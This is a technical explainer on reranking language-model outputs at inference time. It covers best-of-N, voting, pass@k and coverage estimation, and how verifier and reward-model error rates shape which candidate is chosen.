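# Reranking at inference time: whether the verifier or the number of candidates limits the gain, and how reward-model errors decide what is chosen

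## What reranking does and the two ways it can fail

Reranking at inference time is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing it. Because a language model samples its output at random, it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A reranking system generates many answers to a question, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Developers usually class the method as "test-time compute" or "inference scaling" because it uses extra compute to run the model, not to train it.

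The generator is the model that writes the answers. It can also be an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools. The candidate pool is the set of N answers the generator draws for one question. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts candidates without using the true answer, so a benchmark's answer key is not a verifier. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) lists use of the answer key as one of the common reasons a published score fails to carry over to a real product.

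There are several ways to choose an answer using scores. Best-of-N draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling draws candidates one after another and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, note that best-of-N lets the builder fix the amount of compute in advance, whereas the threshold in rejection sampling controls it only indirectly, and the draws are difficult to run in parallel. If the builder caps the number of draws and no candidate passes, the system abstains and returns no answer.

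Majority voting needs no separate checker. The system compares the final answers and returns the most common one. This works for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but hardly at all for an essay or a software patch, where no two candidates are the same. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of very large candidate pools, also tried a hybrid, with votes weighted by each candidate's score.

### Which verifiers can accept a wrong answer

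A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes it as an oracle, meaning that any proof it accepts is correct. It can still fail to accept a correct proof, for instance by running out of time, but the system can then sample another candidate. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone who mistranslates the original question into the formal language will get a valid proof of the wrong statement.

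Every other common verifier can accept wrong answers. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected output, so they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. They can also reject correct solutions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the June 2026 announcement of a coding benchmark, gives examples of both errors. Incomplete tests accept a wrong solution, and tests that demand an exact error string or a particular function name reject a correct one.

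A reward model is trained to give an answer a numerical score that estimates its quality. An outcome reward model scores the whole answer and is usually trained on whether the final result was correct. A process reward model scores the individual steps of the reasoning. Both kinds of score are predictions, and their errors can vary with the kind of answers being scored.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to assess an answer. It works in any subject, but using several judges helps less than one might hope. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among the candidate answers also counts as a verifier, and it fails whenever the generator gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

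Papers use different terms. Stroebl and colleagues use "verification" only for accept-or-reject checks and call scoring "ranking", while Emadi separates checkers from selectors. The distinction is not sharp, because a threshold turns any score into an accept-or-reject decision.

### Two failures on one question

In this invented example, a model is asked what 12 pens cost if they come in packs of three at £2 a pack. The right answer is £8. The two pools below each contain five candidates scored by a reward model, and they differ only in the second draw.

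| Draw | First pool: answer | Score | Second pool: answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £18 | 0.40 | £18 | 0.40 |
| 2 | £6 | 0.09 | £8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | £24 | 0.71 | £24 | 0.71 |
| 4 | £36 | 0.12 | £36 | 0.12 |
| 5 | £24 | 0.66 | £24 | 0.66 |

Best-of-5 returns £24 from both pools. The solution that gives £24 is fluent but makes one mistake, misreading the problem as charging £2 for each pen. All five candidates in the first pool are wrong, so even a perfect verifier could only have rejected them. The second pool contains the right answer, £8, but it scored 0.64 and £24 scored 0.71. Majority voting also returns £24 from both pools. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 0.6 would return £8 from the second pool, but only because the right answer happened to come up before the wrong ones.

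A user cannot tell these two runs apart, since the returned answer and its score are the same. The first pool needs more candidates or a better generator, while the second needs a better verifier or another selection rule. Drawing more candidates may well not help the second pool, because it adds more copies of £24 as well as more copies of £8.

The general form of this is a product of two probabilities:

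$$P(\text{returned answer is correct}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{a correct one is chosen} \mid \text{one exists})$$

The left side is selected accuracy, and the first factor on the right is coverage, also written pass@N. The selection gap is coverage minus selected accuracy, which is the share of questions where the generator produced a correct answer but the system returned an incorrect one. Drawing more candidates can raise coverage but never lower it, while the second factor can rise or fall.

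The identity is little more than the definition of conditional probability, and Emadi points out that it holds exactly even if the candidates are not independent. It assumes that the system returns one of the candidates, so it does not fully describe a system whose selecting component can write a new answer.

Averaging each factor over a test set and then multiplying the averages can give the wrong accuracy. Suppose half the questions are easy, with both factors equal to 1, and half are hard, with both factors equal to 0.2. Each factor averages 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives 0.36, but the true selected accuracy is the average of 1 and 0.04, which is 0.52. The correct second factor for the whole test set is the fraction of questions for which the system returned a correct candidate, counting only questions whose pool held one. Here that is 0.52/0.6, or about 0.87, and multiplying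 it by the first factor, 0.6, gives 0.52.

The second factor can be low even where coverage is almost complete. Iyengar reports that majority voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model of 2024, stays near 43% on the MATH benchmark while coverage reaches 98%. The vote therefore picked a correct answer on about 44% of the questions where at least one sampled answer was correct (43/98). A paper that reported only the 98% would be describing a system that needs the answer key to choose its answers.

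### Counting a verifier's errors

The table below shows the counts for an accept-or-reject verifier judging 100 candidates for a single question, using error rates from a worked example by Emadi.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidate | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong candidate | 4 | 76 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, 4 of 80, or 5%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, 18 of 22, or about 82%.

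If the system returns the first accepted candidate, precision is the share of returned answers that are correct, about 82% here. Allowing more draws makes abstentions rarer but does not make the returned answers more reliable. With 22 acceptances per hundred draws, the system needs between four and five draws on average to accept a candidate.

Precision also depends on the generator, which is easy to forget when a verifier comes with an advertised accuracy. Keep both error rates and move to a harder question, where only 2 candidates in 100 are correct. The verifier now accepts on average 1.8 correct candidates and 4.9 wrong ones, and precision drops to about 27%. With $\pi$ for the generator's accuracy on the question, $T$ for the true positive rate and $F$ for the false positive rate, the formula is

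$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi) F}$$

Accepting a wrong answer is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, because the wrong answer goes to the user, whereas a rejection only requires another draw. The appendix of *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) notes that with a large pool, a verifier can miss some correct solutions as long as its acceptances are reliable. More draws don't help, however, if the verifier rejects every correct solution to a question. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say it is unclear whether it arises in practice.

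If the verifier gives a score, each threshold produces its own table. A very low threshold accepts everything, so the true and false positive rates are both 100%. Raising the threshold lowers both towards zero, at different speeds if the score carries any information. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Dorner and colleagues proved that, on a given question, the accuracy of best-of-N and of rejection sampling depends only on the generator's own accuracy and this curve. With the same generator, a reward model and a judge that have the same curve therefore give the same accuracy.

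### Where the method came from

Later work usually starts from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. The paper supplied a clean experiment and a dataset, GSM8K, of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, with 1,000 held back for testing. It was not the first to rank samples from a language model, and it credits a 2020 system for collaborative storytelling and a concurrent paper on word problems.

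The generator was a GPT-3 model with 6 billion or 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned for two passes over the problems. The team stopped at two because longer training made the generator's answers less varied and sharply reduced the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses. They then drew 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by its final answer alone. A second model, normally of the same size, was trained on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct. A known flaw was that solutions reaching the right number by bad reasoning were labelled correct.

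At test time the system generated 100 solutions, ranked them, and returned the top one. With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly beat the 175-billion-parameter model answering once, a gain the paper equates to a 30-fold increase in model size. With small training sets, the verifier did not help. The 30-fold figure also leaves out the compute used at test time. If compute per word is roughly proportional to parameter count, generating 100 solutions with the small model takes over three times as much compute as generating one with the large model, even without counting the verifier.

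Cobbe and colleagues then varied the number of candidates for the 6-billion-parameter verifier. Performance rose up to 400 candidates and fell beyond that. They attributed the decline to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also let the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Letting only the top 3 to 5 vote worked best with 100 candidates, and letting roughly the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200.

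The number of candidates at which the gain stops depends on the generator, the verifier and the questions together, so there is no reason to expect it to be 400 in every setup. With other models and another reward model, *Large Language Monkeys* found that best-of-N and both forms of voting levelled off before 100 samples, although coverage was nearly complete.

### Where developers use it now

Developers of the largest models report sampling answers in parallel, both for benchmarks and in products, but they vary in how much they explain about how they arrive at the final answer. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, gives the fullest account among the launch documents. The company sampled independent lines of reasoning and chose among them by majority vote or with a learned scoring model. With the scoring model and the compute of 256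 samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Anthropic also plotted pass@N alongside both selection methods, which shows the selection gap. The method was not available to customers at the time.

Coding agents use the same idea. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, without parallel attempts, and gave "high compute" results separately. According to the trade magazine R&D World, the higher figure of 82% came from sampling several attempts, discarding any patch that broke the visible regression tests, and using an internal scoring model to pick from the rest. This is an accept-or-reject verifier followed by best-of-N. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports a rise from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with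 five, using a reward model that the coding agent's developers trained on unit-test outcomes. Both gains are the developers' own figures, and the benchmark measures correctness by running tests, which can be wrong.

The selection step is harder to see in consumer products. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as the thinking model in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. In its April system card, OpenAI (2026) likewise describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in such a setting. "Parallel test-time compute" could equally mean best-of-N, voting or merging.

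Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, writes that Google's Deep Think mode explores several hypotheses at once, and Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* adds that it may revise or combine ideas before it answers. A revised or combined answer can be right even when every original candidate was wrong, so coverage of the original pool does not limit accuracy as it does when a system only selects a candidate.

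## Measuring what the candidate pool contains

Coverage is the highest accuracy any verifier could achieve in a system that returns one of its own candidates. Measuring it requires test questions with known answers and a batch of candidates for each question, marked right or wrong against those answers.

### Estimating coverage from labelled samples

The obvious way to measure coverage at N = 5 is to draw five candidates per question and count the questions with at least one correct candidate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex programming model, warned that this estimate has high variance. They drew n = 200 candidates per question instead, counted the c correct ones, and worked out how often a random subset of k candidates would contain at least one of them. (Their k is the N of best-of-N.) The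 estimate for one question is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction of k-candidate draws that contain no correct answer is the number of ways to pick k wrong candidates divided by the number of ways to pick any k. Suppose a question has 10 candidates and 2 are correct. There are 252 ways to pick five candidates and 56 ways to pick five of the eight wrong ones, so estimated coverage at five draws is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The test set's coverage is the average of these estimates over all questions.

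Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed solve rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate that is too low on average. For example, with an observed rate of 2 in 10 and k = 5, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, or 67%. The observed rate is a noisy version of the true one, and because the curve flattens as p rises, overestimating p raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

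The unbiased formula cannot estimate coverage for k larger than n, and it gives a question with no correct candidates a score of zero at every k, whether its true solve rate is zero or one in a thousand. Precision also depends on the number of questions. With 128 questions and coverage near 60%, the standard error from the choice of questions can reach about 4 points, however many candidates the builder draws for each.

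The count c must come from ground truth. Counting the candidates that the verifier accepts measures how often it accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers will accept at least one from a pool of 100 wrong answers 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance. On HumanEval, their set of 164 programming problems, a fine-tuned Codex solved 37.7% with one sample and 77.5% when the oracle chose among 100. Choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, which requires no tests, solved 44.5%.

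Coverage also depends on the generator's settings. For one small Codex model, the best sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) was 0.2 for a single draw and 0.8 for 100 draws, because varied candidates help only when there are many of them. The length limit can matter even more, because a model that runs out of tokens before stating its answer is counted as wrong. When Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) raised the token limit on their mathematics models in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, pass@64 changed by more than fifty points.

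Training can move accuracy on one draw and coverage over many draws in opposite directions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. It recommends reporting coverage at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 draws. Someone choosing between two generators should compare them at the number of draws the system will use, since the one that does better on a single draw may well do worse at that number.

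### Why an average solve rate misleads

Published results often give only a model's average accuracy p, and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ can greatly overestimate coverage. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time, so the formula gives 96% coverage at 10 draws, but the measured coverage is 61%.

The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so coverage can hardly exceed 84/128, or 66%. It solves the other 84 about 41% of the time on average, and most of them need only a few draws.

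Averaging over questions of unequal difficulty makes the estimate too high, whereas noise in a single question's solve rate makes the shortcut's estimate too low. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two hypothetical models that both score 50% on one draw. The first solves every problem half the time, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. At ten draws, the first has coverage of 99.9% and the second still has 50%, so extra candidates help the first model a great deal and the second not at all.

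### How coverage grows with the number of draws

Most later work builds on the curves in *Large Language Monkeys*, which drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem, or 250 for the software tasks in SWE-bench Lite. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, but no later release in common use has as many samples per problem.

| Generator | Task | Coverage with fewer draws | Coverage with more draws |
|---|---|---|---|
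| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% at 100 | 98.4% at 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% at 1 | 57% at 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% at 1 | 56% at 250 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% at 1 | 7.1% at 10,000 |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% at 10,000 |

Most of the curves roughly follow

$$\text{coverage} \approx \exp(-a k^{-b})$$

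with positive constants a and b for each model and task. The negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the share of unsolved problems once coverage is high, then falls as a power of k. The fit is not universal: Llama-3-8B-Instruct departs from it visibly on a set of formal proofs. The curves also assume perfect selection, which voting and reward models did not come close to on MATH.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a power law is surprising here. On a single problem with solve rate p, the probability that all k draws fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially with k. They confirmed this on individual problems in the Pythia samples, yet the average failure probability across problems falls much more slowly.

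The explanation is the spread of difficulty. After k draws, the generator has probably solved the problems whose solve rate is well above 1/k, and probably not those well below it. The share still unsolved is therefore roughly the share of problems with a solve rate under 1/k. If the density of solve rates near zero behaves like $C p^{b-1}$, that share is

$$\int_0^{1/k} C p^{b-1}\,dp = \frac{C}{b}\,k^{-b}$$

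which is a power law in k. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the exact version, in which the negative log of average coverage approaches $C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$, where Γ is the gamma function. They also proved the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average implies this kind of pile-up of very hard problems.

In the simplest case, solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b = 1. The average failure rate after k draws is then exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after 10 draws and 1% after 100. By comparison, a problem with a solve rate of one half has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of remaining unsolved after 10 draws. A smaller b means more very hard problems, so the average failure rate falls more slowly. With b = 0.3, cutting the unsolved share tenfold takes roughly 2,000 times as many draws.

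The same account explains an exception from earlier experiments on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a harmful request), where success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every prompt in that experiment worked within the sampling budget, so no near-impossible prompts slowed the rise in the average success rate.

This suggests forecasting coverage beyond the samples in hand by fitting a distribution to the solve rates and computing the curve from it, instead of extending the curve directly. On synthetic data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this had about a tenth of the relative error of direct extension. On real samples, Iyengar used 32 draws per problem to forecast coverage at up to 8,192 draws, and a similar method did worse than a plain power law, missing by 3.3 points on average compared with 2.6.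 I don't expect the choice between them to matter much to a builder, and both beat the formula with an average p.

Neither method can establish where coverage will stop rising. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show that coverage converges to the share of questions the generator has a nonzero chance of solving. They call the rest blind spots, and no number of draws from the same generator removes them. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the issues with one attempt. Coverage was 79.0% with eight attempts and 79.2% with sixteen.

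Sunkaraneni and colleagues caution that this flat stretch doesn't establish a ceiling. If the model could solve each remaining issue once in a thousand attempts, going from eight attempts to sixteen would add about 0.2 points, which is what they observed, yet a thousand attempts would solve 63% of those issues. The flat stretch is enough to decide whether a few more attempts are worth running.

### What a second generator adds

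When one generator keeps failing some questions, a developer can draw some of the candidates from a second one. The benefit depends on whether the second model can solve the questions the first one fails, which its average accuracy predicts poorly.

Suppose model A solves half the questions 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Ten draws from A give coverage of 50%. Model B solves the first half 50% of the time and never solves the second half, so replacing five of A's draws with five of B's leaves coverage at 50%. Model C solves every question 10% of the time. Replacing five of A's draws with five of C's raises coverage to 70%, although C's average accuracy is 10% and B's is 25%.

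Iyengar derives the general condition. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two models' solve rates on a question, and let $w_A = (1-p_A)^N$ be the probability that A fails it N times in a row. Moving some of the N draws from A to B can raise coverage exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, w_A \,\log\frac{1-p_A}{1-p_B} \,\right] > 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. The weights make the questions A already solves count for almost nothing, so the comparison is about the questions A leaves unsolved. A builder can check this from a pilot in which both models attempt the same labelled questions.

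Real pairs of models tend to look more like A and B than like A and C. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, and each model has a solve rate below 5% on the same 38 of the 128 problems. Mixing the two models gained 1.6 points, but would have gained 5 if their failures had been unrelated. Across the model pairs that Iyengar tested on MATH and CodeContests, assuming unrelated failures overstated the gain by 2.8 points on average and by up to about 7.

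These are old and fairly weak models, but coding agents show a similar pattern. Iyengar treated each of 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified as one attempt. Of the 500 issues, 26 were resolved by no system and 67 by fewer than 5% of systems. Forecasts of the pool's coverage based on average accuracy alone were off by 7.5 to 11 points, depending on which systems were in the pool.

The 26 issues may not be blind spots, because each system contributed only one attempt and tests that reject correct patches would produce the same zeros. A builder who changes the generator also has to measure coverage again. When Iyengar used only the oldest systems as a small pilot, every method's forecast was far too low because later systems were much stronger.

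### When coverage overstates what a pool is worth

A problem counts as covered if at least one candidate has the correct final answer, no matter how the generator reached it. When there are few possible answers, guessing is enough to produce high coverage. Dragoi and colleagues used a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, reached 100% coverage with 8,192 draws. Picking uniformly at random from 30 values would give 97% coverage after 100 draws, and random picking on a four-option multiple-choice test would give 94% after 10.

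Their proposed remedy is a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves at least a fraction τ of the time. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\,d\tau$$

As k grows, the weights concentrate on thresholds near zero. At k = 100 the average threshold is about 1%, so pass@100 mostly reflects whether a model can solve a problem at all. Averaged over five mathematics tasks, the original Qwen model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. For the best version trained with reinforcement learning, the figures were 33.6% and 23.3%.

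A low solve rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is guessing, though. A valid formal proof found once in a thousand draws is useful because a proof checker can pick it out, yet Cover@0.2 doesn't count it. To judge a candidate pool, I think it is better to compute what random guessing would score at the same N and discount coverage that isn't clearly above that score.

Wrong reasoning can also lead to right answers, even when the answer is hard to guess. *Large Language Monkeys* includes a hand check of 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K's grade-school problems, all of which had been marked correct. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them, including 11 of the 15 from problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. Three of the other four came from one problem whose answer key was wrong, so the model received credit for a wrong answer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that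 answer in 10,000 attempts.

That is reassuring for easy arithmetic, but the check doesn't show how much of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH came from luck. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) flags suspected lucky guesses on AIME-2025, a set of harder competition problems, and concludes that such guesses can inflate pass@k a great deal.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@k, a stricter version of pass@k. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The estimator is the same, but c is the number of candidates with both a correct answer and correct reasoning. In practice, a language model judges whether the reasoning is correct.

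Taşaltı and colleagues tested whether such judges can do this. They took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, but left the final answer unchanged. Three judges accepted 90% to 98% of the original solutions and 92% to 98% of the altered ones. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. The judges might do better on wholesale guesses, which are a more serious fault than one altered number. On this evidence, though, their approval is only weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

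The audit also found that pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@k by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models and by 4.1 points for a current one. The smaller gap doesn't show that current models rarely guess, because two of the three judges mainly responded to whether the final answer was right and accepted the reasoning when it was. The two measures therefore converge whenever most answers are right. Until judges improve, a builder who needs to know how often a model guesses has to read some of the correct candidates, starting with the questions that have the lowest solve rates, because those questions add coverage when N is large.

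## Measuring a verifier for the job of selecting

A builder can also use the labelled candidates collected for measuring coverage to measure the verifier. The builder scores every candidate with the verifier, then compares the scores of correct and wrong candidates. This comparison has to be made separately for each question, because the system only selects among candidates for the same question.

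### One question at a time

The pilot candidates should come from the generator that the finished system will use, at the same settings. Iyengar typically took 8 to 64 candidates per question. The builder then draws an ROC curve for each question using only that question's candidates.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect scores give 1. A question whose candidates are all correct or all wrong has no such pairs, so the average AUC excludes it, although it still contributes to one of the two error rates.

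AUC weighs every pair of a correct and an incorrect candidate equally, but best-of-N returns only the top candidate. Suppose a question has ten labelled candidates, two of them correct. Verifier A ranks the correct ones 2nd and 5th, and verifier B ranks them 1st and 6th. Both verifiers get 12 of the 16 pairs right, so both have an AUC of 0.75, but best-of-N returns a correct candidate only with B.

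To see how they differ at selecting, consider drawing k of the n labelled candidates at random and returning the one with the highest score. The candidate ranked i-th wins if the draw contains it and takes its other k − 1 members from the n − i candidates ranked below it. Without ties, the accuracy of best-of-k on this question is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{best-of-}k} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{correct}} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

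At k = 5, verifier A selects a correct answer in (70 + 5)/252 of the draws, or 30%, and verifier B in (126 + 1)/252, or 50%. Coverage is 78% in both cases, since it depends only on the counts. The two verifiers have the same AUC despite this difference in how often they select a correct answer.

The formula uses the same pool as the unbiased coverage estimate, so it needs no more data once the candidates have labels and scores. Its result gets noisy as k approaches n, because it then depends almost entirely on the one or two highest-scoring candidates for each question. Labeling several times as many candidates as the system will draw is safer.

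### Why pooling flatters a verifier

With 20 candidates, the ROC curve for one question is jagged. Pooling the candidates from all questions gives a smooth curve, but a verifier can then do better on it by recognising easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

A verifier can have a high AUC when candidates are pooled across questions, even if it can't tell apart any two answers to the same question. In an extreme example, an easy question has 8 correct candidates out of 10 and a hard one has 2 out of 10. The verifier scores every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1, so its AUC within each question is 0.5. Pooling the candidates gives 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate. The correct one scores higher in 64 pairs, ties in 32 and scores lower in 4, so the pooled AUC is 0.80.

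Real verifiers show a milder version of this. Iyengar examined 22 attempts by one coding agent at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. A language model scored each attempt by estimating the probability that the patch was right. The scores had an AUC of 0.79 when attempts at all issues were pooled and 0.75 within an issue. An issue's average score correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved it.

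Pooling also distorts error rates, because the same patch verifier was more lenient on easy issues. Iyengar used a pilot of at most six attempts to forecast the system's success with up to 16. Letting the error rates differ between issues cut the average forecast error from 5.35 points to 2.74.

The pooled curve has one proper use, which is to evaluate a verifier for a system that abstains when no score passes a fixed threshold. Such a system compares scores across questions, so a verifier that gives lower scores on hard questions helps it abstain on the right ones. For choosing among candidates, the builder needs the figure calculated within questions.

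### The same verifier on easier and harder questions

A verifier's precision falls on harder questions even if its error rates stay the same. The table shows this drop for a verifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1.

| Share of candidates that are correct | Precision |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

Nine in ten of the verifier's acceptances are right when half the candidates are correct, but only one in three is right when 5% are correct. Its accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 90% in every row. On the 5% question, a program that rejected every candidate would have an accuracy of 95%.

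When the verifier accepts a candidate, the odds that the candidate is correct are multiplied by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. On the question where 5% of candidates are correct, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19, which is a probability of 0.32. A precision of 0.9 on that question would require a multiplier of 171. With the true positive rate still at 0.9, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.005.

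Test sets for verifiers often contain about as many correct answers as wrong ones. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave each verifier four correct and four wrong answers per problem where possible. This is a sensible way to estimate the two error rates, but precision on such a set corresponds to the 50% row of the table. The hard questions for which a builder wants many candidates correspond to rows nearer the bottom.

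### Two quantities called the false positive rate

Papers use "false positive rate" for two quantities that can move in opposite directions. One is the share of wrong answers that pass, which is the meaning used here. The other is the share of passing answers that are wrong, which equals one minus precision and which statisticians call the false discovery rate.

On HumanEval, the share of wrong answers that pass rises with the strength of the generator. Iyengar treated the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ as the truth. Across 17 models, the share went from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small 2023 chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024. The rank correlation between this share and the models' accuracy was 0.97. On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, the correlation was 0.95 across 10 models.

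Stroebl and colleagues, who released the samples that Iyengar reused, found that weaker models have higher false positive rates, measured as the share of passing answers that are wrong. Iyengar presents the rising rate as a replication of this result, but the two papers divide by different totals and their trends run in opposite directions.

Both trends can hold at once. In the table below, every correct answer passes, the pass rates for wrong answers are the two extremes from HumanEval, and the generators' accuracies are invented.

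| Per 1,000 answers | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong | 900 | 150 |
| Wrong and passing | about 14 | about 47 |
| Share of wrong answers that pass | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing answers that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

The strong generator's mistakes are about twenty times as likely to pass the tests, but it makes so few of them that its passing answers are still more reliable. The last row is useful for deciding whether to ship the returned answers, while the row above it helps in judging whether an old test suite will still catch a new generator's mistakes.

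The rise on HumanEval may partly reflect the fact that GPT-4o's wrong answers come from only a few problems, which could be the ones with the least thorough tests. Calculating a separate rate for each problem, as Iyengar did, doesn't remove this effect, because a problem on which a model makes no mistakes contributes no rate.

### How the generator and the question change the errors

Zhou and colleagues controlled for that by comparing generators only on problems where every generator had given at least one wrong answer. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and verifier, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then labelled the answer correct or incorrect.

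The generator's strength still mattered a great deal. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. An acceptance can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1 divided by this false positive rate. The limit is 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B's answers but only 1.2 for Qwen3-32B's, so the verdict on the stronger model's answers is close to worthless.

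Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes the generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves or make obvious errors, while strong ones tend to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. A separate language model checked the solutions for surface errors and found fewer as the generators got stronger, which fits this explanation.

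Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but their acceptance of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Their written reasoning suggests that they rejected more correct answers on hard problems because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and their own solutions were sometimes wrong. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

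This is a problem for reranking because the verifier rejects more of the correct candidates on hard questions, where they are already scarce. A stronger verifier did not help much on these questions. On hard mathematics problems, the average of verifiers' accuracy on correct answers and on wrong answers levelled off at about 65%, however good the verifiers were at solving problems themselves.

Verification helps weak and medium-strength generators most. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, using GPT-4o as the verifier cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. With the strongest generators, neither GPT-4o nor the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B added more than about 10 points. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, but Zhou and colleagues found the same effect of generator strength with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,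 so there is some reason to expect it in newer systems.

When a verifier outputs scores, setting a separate threshold for each generator can offset a tendency to pass more wrong answers from a stronger generator. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers to MATH-500 from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the weaker 8B version. At a fixed threshold, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

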